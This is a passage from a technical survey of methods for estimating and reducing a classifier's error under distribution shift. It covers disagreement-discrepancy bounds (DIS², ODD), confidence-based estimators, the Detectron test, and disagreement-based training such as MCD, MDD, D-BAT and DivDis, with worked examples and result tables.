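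There is some evidence that robust training helps here, but the reason is less clear. DPO's loss is essentially a classification loss on a single number, the model's margin between the two answers. The result of Hu and colleagues should therefore apply to the Kullback-Leibler version, which would make it ordinary DPO with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Some of these pairs come from people with unusual preferences, but others may be labelling mistakes, and the method can't separate the two without further information.

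## What can disagreement reveal about a model's error without labels?

Neither adaptation nor robust training estimates how often a model will be wrong on the target. A hospital about to install a diagnostic network may have thousands of unlabelled images from its own scanners and no money for labels. DIS², the method introduced in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023), uses such images to bound the network's error. It trains a critic to give the same answers as the network on source images and different answers on target images. If the critic can't disagree much more on the target than on the source, the network's error has probably not risen much.

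### From disagreement to a bound

Suppose the same function f gives the correct labels on S and T. The disagreement discrepancy between two models h and g is

Δ(h, g) = R(h, g; T) − R(h, g; S),

the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. It can be negative. If g is f itself, the two rates are h's error rates, so

R(h; T) = R(h; S) + Δ(h, f).

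A learner can measure the first term on the right but not the second, which depends on the target labels. DIS² replaces f with a critic c. If Δ(h, c) is at least as large as Δ(h, f), then

R(h; T) ≤ R(h; S) + Δ(h, c).

The learner can estimate Δ(h, c) from unlabelled inputs, because it only compares the answers of two models that the learner already has.

The discrepancy distance is the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of models in H, whereas Δ fixes one model as the one under test and searches only for the other, its critic. In the four-cell example, the correct model cuts after B, and its best critic cuts one cell earlier or later. The two disagree on 40% of the target and 10% of the source, so Δ is 0.3. The bound for the correct model falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while its true error is 0. The faulty model cuts after A, and its best critic cuts after C. They disagree on 80% of the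 target and 20% of the source, so Δ is 0.6. Adding the source error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.7, which is no better than before, while the true error is 0.4.

The second bound is loose because the critic mislabels cell C. The source labels contradict this critic, but DIS² requires it to match the model's predictions on the source data, not the labels. The local discrepancy of Cortes and colleagues uses the source labels and can give exactly 0.4 for the faulty model.

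DIS² also works in cases where reweighting fails. If we remove B and C from the source, DRO over an f-divergence ball gives the faulty model a worst-case error of zero at every radius. The critic that cuts after C now agrees with the faulty model on all of the source but disagrees with it on 80% of the target, so the DIS² bound is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the correct model.

### Allowing for finite samples

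In practice, the learner measures the source error and both disagreement rates on held-out samples of n_S source examples and n_T target inputs. Each source example enters the calculation twice, once in the error of h and once in the disagreement between h and c. It adds 1/n_S if h is wrong and c agrees with h, subtracts 1/n_S if h is right and c disagrees, and otherwise has no effect. Each target input adds 1/n_T or nothing. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded, independent terms is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

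R(h; T) ≤ R(h; Ŝ) + Δ̂(h, c) + √((4/n_S + 1/n_T) · log(1/δ)/2),

where Δ̂ is the discrepancy on the held-out samples. The 4 appears because a source example can change the total by twice as much as a target input can, and the inequality squares the range.

At δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.05 with 5,000 source examples and 5,000 target inputs. It is about 0.19 with 5,000 source examples and 68 target inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments. The bound has no term for the complexity of H, because the held-out data are used only to evaluate two existing models. In the bounds of Mansour and colleagues, a complexity term could add as much as 8.

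### Training the critic

The network h stays fixed throughout. The rest of the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the source examples and the unlabelled target inputs into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a critic on the training part with two losses. On the source, it pays a penalty for departing from the class that h predicts. On the target, it pays a penalty for scoring that class above the average of the others.
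3. Repeat with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add the held-out source error, the discrepancy and the sampling term.

For example, suppose a network has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source examples and 25% of target examples. With 5,000 examples from each domain, the bound on target error is 0.08 + (0.25 − 0.03) + 0.05 = 0.35, where the 0.05 allows for sampling error. The network should therefore get at least 65% of target examples right.

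The result depends heavily on which critics the learner allows. A deep critic could learn to recognise target images, disagree with the network on those and copy its answers on all others, which would give a discrepancy near 1 for almost any visible shift. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics. The critic's input is either the features from the network's last hidden layer or the logits, which are the scores (one per class) that the network turns into probabilities. The logits contain less information, so the bound they give is lower but riskier.

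Even linear critics overfit. In a comparison of training losses, Rosenfeld and Garg found that their critics' discrepancy averaged 0.83 on the training inputs but only 0.33 on held-out ones. A critic that generalised better might have had a higher held-out discrepancy, which would have raised the bound.

### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem assumes that Δ(h, f) is no larger than Δ(h, c). As Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, adding the source error to both sides turns this assumption into the bound. Their proof therefore establishes only the allowance for sampling error, and support for the rest of the bound has to come from experiments or from reasons to find the assumption plausible.

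Their first reason is that training chooses the critic to disagree with h on the target, while nobody chooses the true labels for that purpose. Their second is evidence that simple functions of a network's features can label shifted data well, such as Kirichenko and colleagues' success in refitting only the last layer. If f is itself a linear function of the features, the best linear critic must have at least as large a discrepancy as f. In the first version of their own paper, they also state the general principle that if every reasonably simple rule fitting the source labels implies a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true rule.

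The assumption can fail if the labelling rule changes. In the earlier example, two clinics receive identical streams of photographs, but their graders give opposite answers on a fraction d of them. Any critic c disagrees with h equally often at both clinics, so Δ(h, c) is zero. If h makes no errors at the first clinic, the bound on its error at the second is zero before the sampling term is added, but its actual error there is d.

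Adversarially trained features also undermine it. From any critic, one can build a domain classifier that answers "source" where h and c agree and "target" where they disagree. Its accuracy, averaged over the two domains, is

½ · [1 − R(h, c; S) + R(h, c; T)] = (1 + Δ(h, c))/2.

A critic with a discrepancy of 0.6 thus gives a domain classifier with 80% accuracy. DANN and CDAN train the features to make domain classifiers less accurate. If no domain classifier that can represent this comparison exceeds 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.1. The bound is then at most ten points above the source error, plus the sampling term, even if the features have matched cats in one domain with dogs in the other. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption before testing it.

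With target labels, one can sometimes confirm that the assumption holds. The measured target error must be below the measured bound by a margin that allows for sampling error in the other direction. Rosenfeld and Garg used δ = 0.000001 and left out target sets with fewer than 500 examples. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the remaining shifts when the critic took features as input, but for only 25.7% when it took logits. Their introduction claims to have proved the assumption for more than half the datasets, which therefore seems to refer to the looser version, with features. The unconfirmed cases aren't evidence against the assumption, because the required margin is about 25 points even with 5,000 source and 500 target examples.

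### Estimates from confidence

Rosenfeld and Garg compared DIS² with four methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence, the probability that it gives to its predicted class.

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence on target inputs as the estimated accuracy.
- Difference of confidences starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between source and target.
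- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the threshold that a share of source examples equal to the source accuracy exceeds. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is the estimate.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target would have to move to match the distribution of source labels, and takes this as the estimated error.

Suppose a network is right on 90% of source examples, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of source examples. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 75% of target examples, ATC estimates a target accuracy of 75%. The version in the experiments uses the entropy of all the predicted probabilities instead of the highest probability.

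All four methods depend on how confidence relates to accuracy on the target, which a learner can't check without labels. For the plant-disease network of Xiang and colleagues, average confidence would have overestimated accuracy on field images by almost 48 points. Rosenfeld and Garg first recalibrated every network's confidence on source data, but this doesn't ensure calibration on the target.

### Results on eleven image datasets

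The tests used images of objects, satellite images and tissue slides. Some shifts were artificial, such as added frost or blur, while others came from a change of hospital, period or image style. The researchers trained networks with ERM, two non-adversarial adaptation methods, and the adversarial methods DANN and CDAN. The table shows how often each estimation method's predicted error was at least as high as the true error (coverage) and the average gap between the two. It also shows how much each method overestimated accuracy, on average, when it did so. The last column is for networks trained with DANN and CDAN, and the others are for the remaining networks.

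| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average overestimate when too optimistic | Coverage, DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 0.109 | 0.119 | 3.3% |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 0.105 | 0.124 | 1.7% |
| ATC | 28.9% | 0.067 | 0.082 | 13.3% |
| COT | 25.6% | 0.070 | 0.086 | 16.7% |
| DIS², features | 100% | 0.281 | none | 100% |
| DIS², logits | 98.9% | 0.149 | 0.001 | 75.0% |
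| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.089 | 0.077 | 43.3% |

(The first version of the paper gives 0.150 for the error of DIS² with logits and 30.0% for the coverage of ATC.)

With logits, DIS² overestimated accuracy in about one of every 90 predictions, and then only by a tenth of a point. Its typical prediction was 15 points too low. ATC overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases and average confidence did so in 90%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an unbiased estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg also report that these overestimates grew as accuracy fell.

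DIS² relies partly on its sampling term to avoid underestimating error. Without that term, the predicted error was too low in about a quarter of cases, by 7.7 points on average. Chance could explain some of these shortfalls, especially with small target sets. In others, the critic's discrepancy may have been too small, and collecting more data would then shrink the sampling term without correcting the discrepancy.

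On DANN and CDAN features, coverage fell to 75%, as expected from the argument about domain classifiers. When DIS² overestimated accuracy there, it did so by about five points on average, compared with ten for ATC. The version that uses the full features still had 100% coverage. The adversarial training had evidently not matched the features perfectly, so a linear critic could still find enough disagreement for the bound to hold.

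Adding a constant to the other methods' error estimates can make them less likely to overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg set one dataset aside at a time and chose the constant using target labels from the others. With a 95% coverage target, ATC reached 94.4% on the datasets set aside, with a mean error of 0.150. COT had the same coverage and a mean error of 0.140, slightly lower than that of DIS² with logits, although Rosenfeld and Garg write that the correction leaves the older methods with higher errors. DIS² does better in the cases outside that coverage, where the corrected ATC and COT still overestimated accuracy by 8.8 and 6.5 points on average. It also needs no labelled target data from other problems.

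Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to tighten the bound by giving the critic only the main directions of variation in the features, but with too few directions the bound became invalid for many shifts. One warning sign was that the critic took longer to learn to agree with the network on the source. They scored this by dividing the critic's highest agreement by its initial agreement plus the total size of its rises and falls. A critic that goes from 60% to 80%, back to 70% and then to 90% scores 0.9/1.1, about 0.82, while a steady climb scores 1. Accepting only scores above 0.9 gave a mean error of 0.13 and a coverage of 88%, and a cut-off of 0.8 gave 0.10 and 73%. The score needs no target labels, but changing the cut-off only trades coverage for accuracy.

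### Ignoring disagreement where the domains overlap

If an input is equally common in the source and the target, a critic gains as much by disagreeing with h on the target as it loses by disagreeing on the source. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic needlessly pessimistic. Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy leaves out the region where both distributions have density above α. They justify this by assuming that h's errors in this region contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

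This assumption is doubtful if frequencies change within the overlap. In the four-cell example, every cell has mass of at least 0.1 in both distributions, so with α = 0.05 the overlap is the whole line. The new discrepancy is then zero for every critic, and the faulty model's bound equals its source error of 0.1. Its actual error on the target is 0.4, because B is four times as common there.

In practice, Mishra and Liu don't estimate densities, which is hard for images. Their procedure uses a domain classifier instead:

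1. Train a domain classifier on the features or logits from both domains.
2. Start the critic as a copy of h.
3. Train the critic with the two losses of DIS², but multiply the target loss on each input by the domain classifier's probability that the input comes from the target.
4. Train 30 critics, keep the one with the largest discrepancy, and compute the bound as before.

With a perfect domain classifier, the weight on an input x is its target probability, T(x)/(S(x) + T(x)). If we count disagreements instead of using a surrogate loss, disagreeing improves the critic's objective only where this weight times T(x) exceeds S(x). T(x) must therefore be more than about 1.62 times S(x), whereas under DIS² it only has to be larger than S(x). The weights don't change the result for the four cells, because B and C are four times as common in the target as in the source.

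Under a milder shift, ODD can tighten the bound or make it too low. Suppose the source masses are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the target masses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. B and C are now only 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so the ideal ODD critic agrees with h everywhere. For the correct model, the bound falls from 0.1 under DIS² to 0 under ODD, which is the model's true error. For the faulty model, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, below the true error of 0.3.

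On 4,000 artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs, ODD's advantage over DIS² grew with the overlap between the domains. The DIS² critics began to disagree with h even on the source, while the ODD critics did not. Mishra and Liu then compared the two methods on ten of Rosenfeld and Garg's image datasets and the CivilComments task. The table shows the results using logits.

| Networks | Measure | DIS² | ODD |
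|---|---|---|---|
| Not domain-adversarial | Mean absolute error | 0.153 | 0.119 |
| Not domain-adversarial | Coverage | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| DANN and CDAN | Mean absolute error | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| DANN and CDAN | Coverage | 75.0% | 73.3% |

ODD reduced the mean error by about a fifth on the first group of networks. But its bound was too low in 6.6% of cases, although δ = 0.01 permits only 1%. Mishra and Liu describe the excess as marginal and suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. The milder four-cell shift suggests that even a perfect domain classifier might not prevent the excess. When ODD overestimated accuracy on these networks, it did so by 2.9 points on average, much less than ATC's 8.2. On DANN and CDAN features, its average overestimate was 7.4 points, compared with 5.0 for DIS², because matched features make the domains appear to overlap more.

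### Testing for a harmful shift

Bounds of this kind need a fairly large target sample. With 5,000 source examples and ten target inputs, the sampling term in DIS² is 0.48. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) uses critics for a simpler task, detecting whether the inputs have shifted in a way that could harm the model. Its test, the Detectron, works with ten target inputs.

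The reasoning is that if the new inputs come from the source distribution, a critic can disagree on them only by memorising individual cases, and disagreeing on fresh source inputs should be just as hard. If the new inputs lie where the source data leave the answer open, disagreement should be easier. The test has five steps:

1. Train a critic, starting from a copy of the model, to predict the correct labels on the source training data and to disagree with the model on the n new inputs.
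2. Stop training if the critic's accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than five points.
3. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagrees and train another on the rest, up to five critics in all. Record the share of the n inputs on which at least one of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with n fresh source inputs in place of the new ones.
5. Report a shift if the share from step 3 exceeds 95% of the shares from step 4.

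In training, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new inputs, and each source example has a weight of 1. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, which is less than one correct answer on the source data. The critics should therefore lose source accuracy only as a last resort.

The critics are scored on the same inputs they train on, so their disagreement rate does not estimate the model's error. With enough training, they would disagree on every input from either distribution. The test is still sound, because the critics overfit in the same way in the comparison runs on source inputs. With no shift, the disagreement rate on the new inputs should exceed the cut-off about 5% of the time.

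A second version of the test averages the predicted probabilities of the model and its critics on each input, computes the entropy of the average, and compares these entropies between new and source inputs. It can detect increased uncertainty even if no critic's top prediction changes.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts. Their network's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set. On Camelyon17, which consists of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at a new hospital. The third task was diagnosing heart disease from nine measurements such as age and blood pressure. When the patients came from different hospital databases, the AUC of a model built from decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table shows how often each method detected the shift over 100 random samples, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The third column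 gives the best result among seven other methods for each row.

| Shift | New inputs | Best other method | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 98% | 82% | 100% |

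The Detectron's advantage was largest on Camelyon17, where ten images were almost always enough to detect the shift. On ten images from CIFAR-10.1, the gain was within the margin of error. On heart disease data with 50 patients, a plain domain classifier detected the shift more often than the Detectron's disagreement version did. The entropy version did at least as well as every competitor in all six rows of the results table. The test takes more computation than the simplest of the other methods, but Ginsberg and colleagues rate it as similar to methods that may also train several networks. On CIFAR-10, training five critics took up to two minutes on one processor, so 100 calibration rounds would take about three hours, though these can run before deployment.

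All three shifts lowered performance, so these results don't show whether the Detectron ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if some set of models that all do well on the source disagree more often on the target than on the source. Such disagreement is only a sign of possible harm. In the four-cell example, the cuts after A, B and C all have a source error of at most 10%, and they disagree much more often on the target. The shift is therefore harmful by this definition, even though the correct model makes no errors on either distribution.

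The choice of critic also matters. In an artificial example with a curved boundary between the classes, Ginsberg and colleagues found that linear critics could not disagree on shifted inputs at all. Quadratic critics could disagree on distant inputs, and more flexible critics could disagree even on inputs near the training data.

### Agreement across many models

Another approach compares many ordinary models instead of training a critic. On some shifts, models' target accuracy rises almost linearly with their source accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. The two ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues compared show this pattern. Anyone who knows the line can estimate a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

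Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022 in a paper of that name, avoids this. The rate at which two networks give the same answer needs no labels on either side. Baek and colleagues observed that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow the same one. Suppose one pair agrees on 80% of the source and 64% of the target, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.1, and a network with 85% source accuracy should then have a target accuracy of about 69.5%. (The actual method first rescales the percentages, which makes the relation closer to a straight line.)

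The method can give good estimates, but nothing in the unlabelled data guarantees that the two lines coincide. Rosenfeld and Garg group it with ATC and COT, and argue that relying on any of them means assuming that an unstated condition that held on past benchmarks will also hold on the next shift.

On some shifts, source and target accuracy do not fall on a line, as with Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell networks. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results are more extreme. With early stopping, ERM and group DRO had average accuracies of 93.8% and 93.2%, but worst-group accuracies of 6.7% and 86.0%. If the target consisted only of the group on which ERM did worst, source accuracy would not predict target accuracy.

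Agreement can be just as misleading, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two ERM networks each have 6.7% accuracy on that group. With only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they must agree on at least 86.6% of the group's images. They would agree on at least 87.6% of the source images. Agreement might therefore hardly change while accuracy fell by 87 points.

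A more varied set of networks would expose the problem. The ERM network and the group DRO network must agree on at least 87% of the source, but they can agree on at most 20.7% of this group. The point for this pair would lie far from any line through the ERM pairs. Training the group DRO network required group labels, whereas a critic has to find a similar disagreement from unlabelled target inputs.

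## Can training with disagreement make a model more robust?

The critics described so far test a model after training. Researchers also use disagreement during training, in two opposite ways. Maximum classifier discrepancy and margin disparity discrepancy change a network's features until its classifiers stop disagreeing on the target. D-BAT and DivDis train models to disagree on the target so that one of them might rely on the right feature.

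### Changing the features until two classifiers agree

DANN's domain classifier takes no account of the boundaries between classes, so target features can match the source fairly well and still lie close to a boundary. To avoid this, Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replaced the domain classifier with a second label predictor. In their method, MCD, two classifiers share one feature extractor. Their difference on an input is

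d = (1/K) · Σ |p₁(k) − p₂(k)|, summed over the K classes,

where p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the probabilities that they give to class k. If one classifier gives two classes 90% and 10% and the other gives them 30% and 70%, d is 0.6. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both classifiers to label the source correctly.
2. Keep the features fixed, and train the classifiers to increase d on target inputs while still labelling the source correctly.
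3. Keep the classifiers fixed, and train the feature extractor to reduce d on target inputs. Repeat this step two to four times on each batch.

These steps approximate the discrepancy distance. If both classifiers fit the source data, they hardly disagree on it, so the distance depends almost entirely on their disagreement on the target data. Step 2 finds a pair of classifiers with a large disagreement on the target, and step 3 reduces that disagreement.

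In the four-cell example with B and C missing from the source, the cuts after A and after C both fit the source but disagree on B and C, which make up 80% of the target. Step 3 can remove the disagreement by giving B the same features as A, and C the same features as D, which reduces the target error to zero. But giving B the features of D, and C the features of A, also removes the disagreement and produces a target error of 80%. Training in small steps probably favours the correct match, because B starts next to A, but the objective has the same value for both.

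One clear advantage of MCD over DANN is that different class proportions in the source and target don't force the model to make errors. Target features only have to lie where the source has examples, and don't have to occur as often as they do in the source.

The table shows target accuracy with four repeats of step 3. Most of the DANN figures for digits and signs come from earlier papers, so those comparisons are only approximate.

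| Source → target | Source only | DANN | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 67.1% | 71.1% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| MNIST → USPS | 76.7% | 77.1% | 94.2% |
| USPS → MNIST | 63.4% | 73.0% | 94.1% |
| VisDA-2017 | 52.4% | 57.4% | 71.9% |

On VisDA-2017, DANN did worse than source-only training on five of the 12 classes. MCD did better than source-only training on all 12, though with two or three repeats of step 3 it fell slightly behind on one or two.

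Saito and colleagues then trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, using video-game images as the source and real photographs as the target. They scored each network by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Their method raised one network's average score from 22.2% to 39.7%, compared with 32.8% for DANN. Here two repeats worked better than four, so the best number depends on the task. With an older network, the average rose only from 24.9% to 28.8%, and the score for people fell from 52.1% to 25.2%.

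*Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Kim and Wang, 2021) extends MCD to any number of classifiers. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) criticises MCD for considering only classifiers that fit the source. The true target rule may not be among them, so the method is unlikely to suit very large shifts.

### One model and its critic

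In *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) fix one member of the pair as the current model, so training only has to search for its critic. Their bound follows from three inequalities. Let g be the model in H with the lowest combined error, λ, on the two domains.

1. By the triangle inequality, R(h; T) ≤ R(h, g; T) + R(g; T).
2. R(h, g; T) equals R(h, g; S) + Δ(h, g), and Δ(h, g) is at most the largest Δ(h, c) over all critics c in H.
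3. By the triangle inequality again, R(h, g; S) ≤ R(h; S) + R(g; S).

Adding these up gives

R(h; T) ≤ R(h; S) + max Δ(h, c) + λ.

DIS² uses the same discrepancy but replaces λ with an assumption about the critic. In the four-cell example, λ is zero, so the bounds match those from DIS².

Zhang and colleagues then replace the count of errors with a margin loss. A network gives each class a score, and the margin of a class is half the difference between its score and the highest other score. The loss is 1 if the correct class has a margin of zero or less, and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value τ. With τ = 1, a correct answer that scores 3 when the next-highest class scores 2 still has a loss of 0.5. The margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) is the largest value of Δ when this loss measures how far the critic is from confidently giving the model's answer.

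The finite-sample version of the bound multiplies one complexity term by 2K²/τ. For the 31 classes of Office-31 and τ = 1, that factor is 1,922, so the bound is almost certainly vacuous for a deep network. The bound also contains λ, and Redko and colleagues list the bound among those with a term that the learner can't estimate.

The training method follows the bound closely, though not exactly. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts and p_c(ŷ) the critic's probability for that class. The critic maximises

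γ · [average over S of log p_c(ŷ)] + [average over T of log(1 − p_c(ŷ))],

where γ = exp(τ). A gradient reversal layer trains the features to make this quantity smaller, while the model itself learns from the source labels. If the features match perfectly, the best critic gives ŷ a probability of γ/(1 + γ) in both domains, which is 80% for γ = 4. The logarithms replace the margin loss because its gradients often vanish, and the model's own last layers receive no gradient from the discrepancy.

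When Zhang and colleagues trained the critic without adapting the features to it, the measured discrepancy soon reached 1, so the bound was vacuous before adaptation. The table shows average target accuracy with a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Source only | DANN | MCD | CDAN with entropy weights | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| Office-Home | 46.1% | 57.6% | not given | 65.8% | 68.1% |
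| VisDA-2017 | not given | not given | 69.2% | 70.0% | 74.6% |

The margin improved accuracy only slightly. On Office-31, accuracy was 87.6% with no margin (γ = 1), 88.9% with γ = 4 and 88.6% with γ = 6, so the method was about as accurate as CDAN even without a margin.

MCD and MDD, like DANN, cannot detect swapped classes once the source and target features match. MDD minimises the same kind of disagreement that DIS² measures, so a DIS² bound for a network trained with MDD would probably be low even if the network's target error were high.

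### When shape and colour both fit

Suppose the source contains equal numbers of red circles with label 1 and blue squares with label 0. The target also contains red squares and blue circles. At least four rules fit the source perfectly:

| Image | Colour | Shape | Red and circle | Red or circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
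| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

ERM tends to find the rule that is easiest for the network to learn, which here is probably colour. If the true rule is shape and the four kinds of image are equally common in the target, a model that uses colour is wrong on half of the target images. Group DRO and JTT can't correct this, because both need source examples on which the colour rule fails, and the source has none.

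Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agree to Disagree* that MCD fails here too. In step 1, the feature extractor may keep colour and discard shape. Step 2 leaves the features fixed, so neither classifier can use shape, and the two cannot disagree about a red square.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues proposed D-BAT (short for "diversity by disagreement training"), which trains separate networks one after another. The first, h, is an ordinary ERM model. The second, g, minimises

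[average source loss of g] + α · [average of A(x) over a set U of unlabelled inputs],

A(x) = −log[p_h(0) · p_g(1) + p_h(1) · p_g(0)].

p_h and p_g are the two models' probabilities for each label. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models disagree when a label is sampled at random from each model's probabilities. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one predicted class as label 1 and groups the rest as label 0. Each later model learns to disagree, on average, with all the earlier ones.

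Suppose h follows colour and U contains only red squares and blue circles. On a red square, p_h(1) is 1, so A reduces to −log p_g(0). On a blue circle, it reduces to −log p_g(1). Both are zero if g follows the shape rule, giving squares label 0 and circles label 1. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this case.

If U contains all four kinds of image in equal numbers, the second term also pushes g towards wrong answers on red circles and blue squares. With α = 1, the best g gives a red circle a 67% probability of label 1, so g still classifies it correctly. With α = 2, the probability falls to 50%.

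Unlike a DIS² critic, g must match the true source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues reason that if some rule is correct on both domains, h's target error is at most its largest disagreement with any model that fits the source. The local discrepancy of Cortes and colleagues restricts the comparison similarly. Marchant and colleagues point out that D-BAT's loss is not guaranteed to maximise actual disagreement.

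### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, looked for models whose answers are independent rather than opposite. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. It minimises

Σ L(i) + a · Σ I(i, j) + b · Σ D(i),

where L(i) is the source loss of head i, and the middle sum runs over pairs of heads. I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target:

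I(i, j) = Σ P(u, v) · log[P(u, v)/(P(u) · P(v))], summed over all pairs of answers u and v.

P(u, v) is the share of target inputs for which head i predicts u and head j predicts v, and P(u) and P(v) are the shares for each head alone. The mutual information is zero if the two heads' predictions are independent. D(i) measures how far the class proportions predicted by head i are from the expected proportions, usually those of the source. It discourages a head from putting every target input in the same class.

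With equal numbers of the four kinds of image, colour and shape are independent, so a colour head and a shape head have zero mutual information. Two identical colour heads have a mutual information of 0.69, the maximum. Unlike step 2 of MCD, this loss also trains the shared features, which favours features that keep information about shape.

Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure. If the unlabelled data contain only red squares and blue circles, the shape head and the colour head always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 0.69, the same as if they always agreed, so DivDis would avoid the pair it ought to find. This criticism is correct for such data, but the target data in Lee and colleagues' artificial example include all four combinations of shape and colour.

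D-BAT has the reverse problem when every combination is present. Suppose each target image has a faint watermark that no source image has. The rule "follow colour, but reverse the answer if there is a watermark" fits the source and disagrees with the colour model on every target image. The shape rule disagrees with the colour model on only half of them, so D-BAT's loss is lower for the useless watermark rule. DivDis would reject that rule, because its target predictions are the exact opposite of the colour model's and so have the maximum mutual information with them. However, DivDis could still accept a rule that follows colour on source images and an unrelated property, such as the direction of the light, on watermarked ones.

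Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when it is easier to tell the unlabelled data apart from the source data than to learn a different feature. Larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily and need a smaller α. In the paper, α ranged from 1 down to one millionth.

### Combining or choosing the models

Averaging a colour model and a shape model gives a probability of about 50% on red squares and blue circles. This identifies the images as uncertain but doesn't classify them. Pagliardini and colleagues tested the effect by training four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled data. They then ran the models on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. For most of these images, the highest class probability in D-BAT's average was below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble's often exceeded 0.9. D-BAT's accuracy on the five known classes was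 91.2%, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary ensemble.

Choosing a single model requires more information, so DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads differ, obtains labels for the m inputs on which they differ most, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on those inputs. In the shape-and-colour example, the label of one red square is enough. If the images are chosen at random instead, seven are needed for a 99% chance of including at least one red square or blue circle.

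Real heads make other mistakes, so a single label may mislead. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. Suppose there are two classes, and the better of two heads is right on 80% of the images where they disagree. Choosing between the heads with 16 independent labels from such images would select the worse one about 0.4% of the time. If the better head is right on only 60% of these images, the chance rises to about 21%, though the two heads are also closer in accuracy.

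DivDis also works without target labels if a person knows which part of an image should matter. Lee and colleagues drew heat maps of the regions each head relied on. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

For D-BAT, the researchers chose the model with the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set. In most of the experiments, this set came from the target distribution, so those results depend on many more target labels than the 16 that DivDis uses.

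### Results for D-BAT

In three artificial datasets, a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label perfectly on the source, but only the complex one does so on the target. One dataset consists of coloured digits, with one colour per digit on the source and random colours on the target. The other two join an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to an image of a piece of clothing or a vehicle. The table shows test accuracy for the better of two models.

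| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the target | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(In the last column, the coloured-digit test had only five classes, and ERM scored 27.1%. ERM also scored 51.7% on the corresponding Office-Home test.)

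ERM was close to chance on the artificial datasets, and D-BAT did much better. Pagliardini and colleagues report a significant improvement on all the natural datasets, but on Office-Home the difference was within the margin of error. Averaging the two D-BAT models instead of choosing one gave 91.9% on Camelyon17 and 87.5% on Waterbirds, slightly below the better single model.

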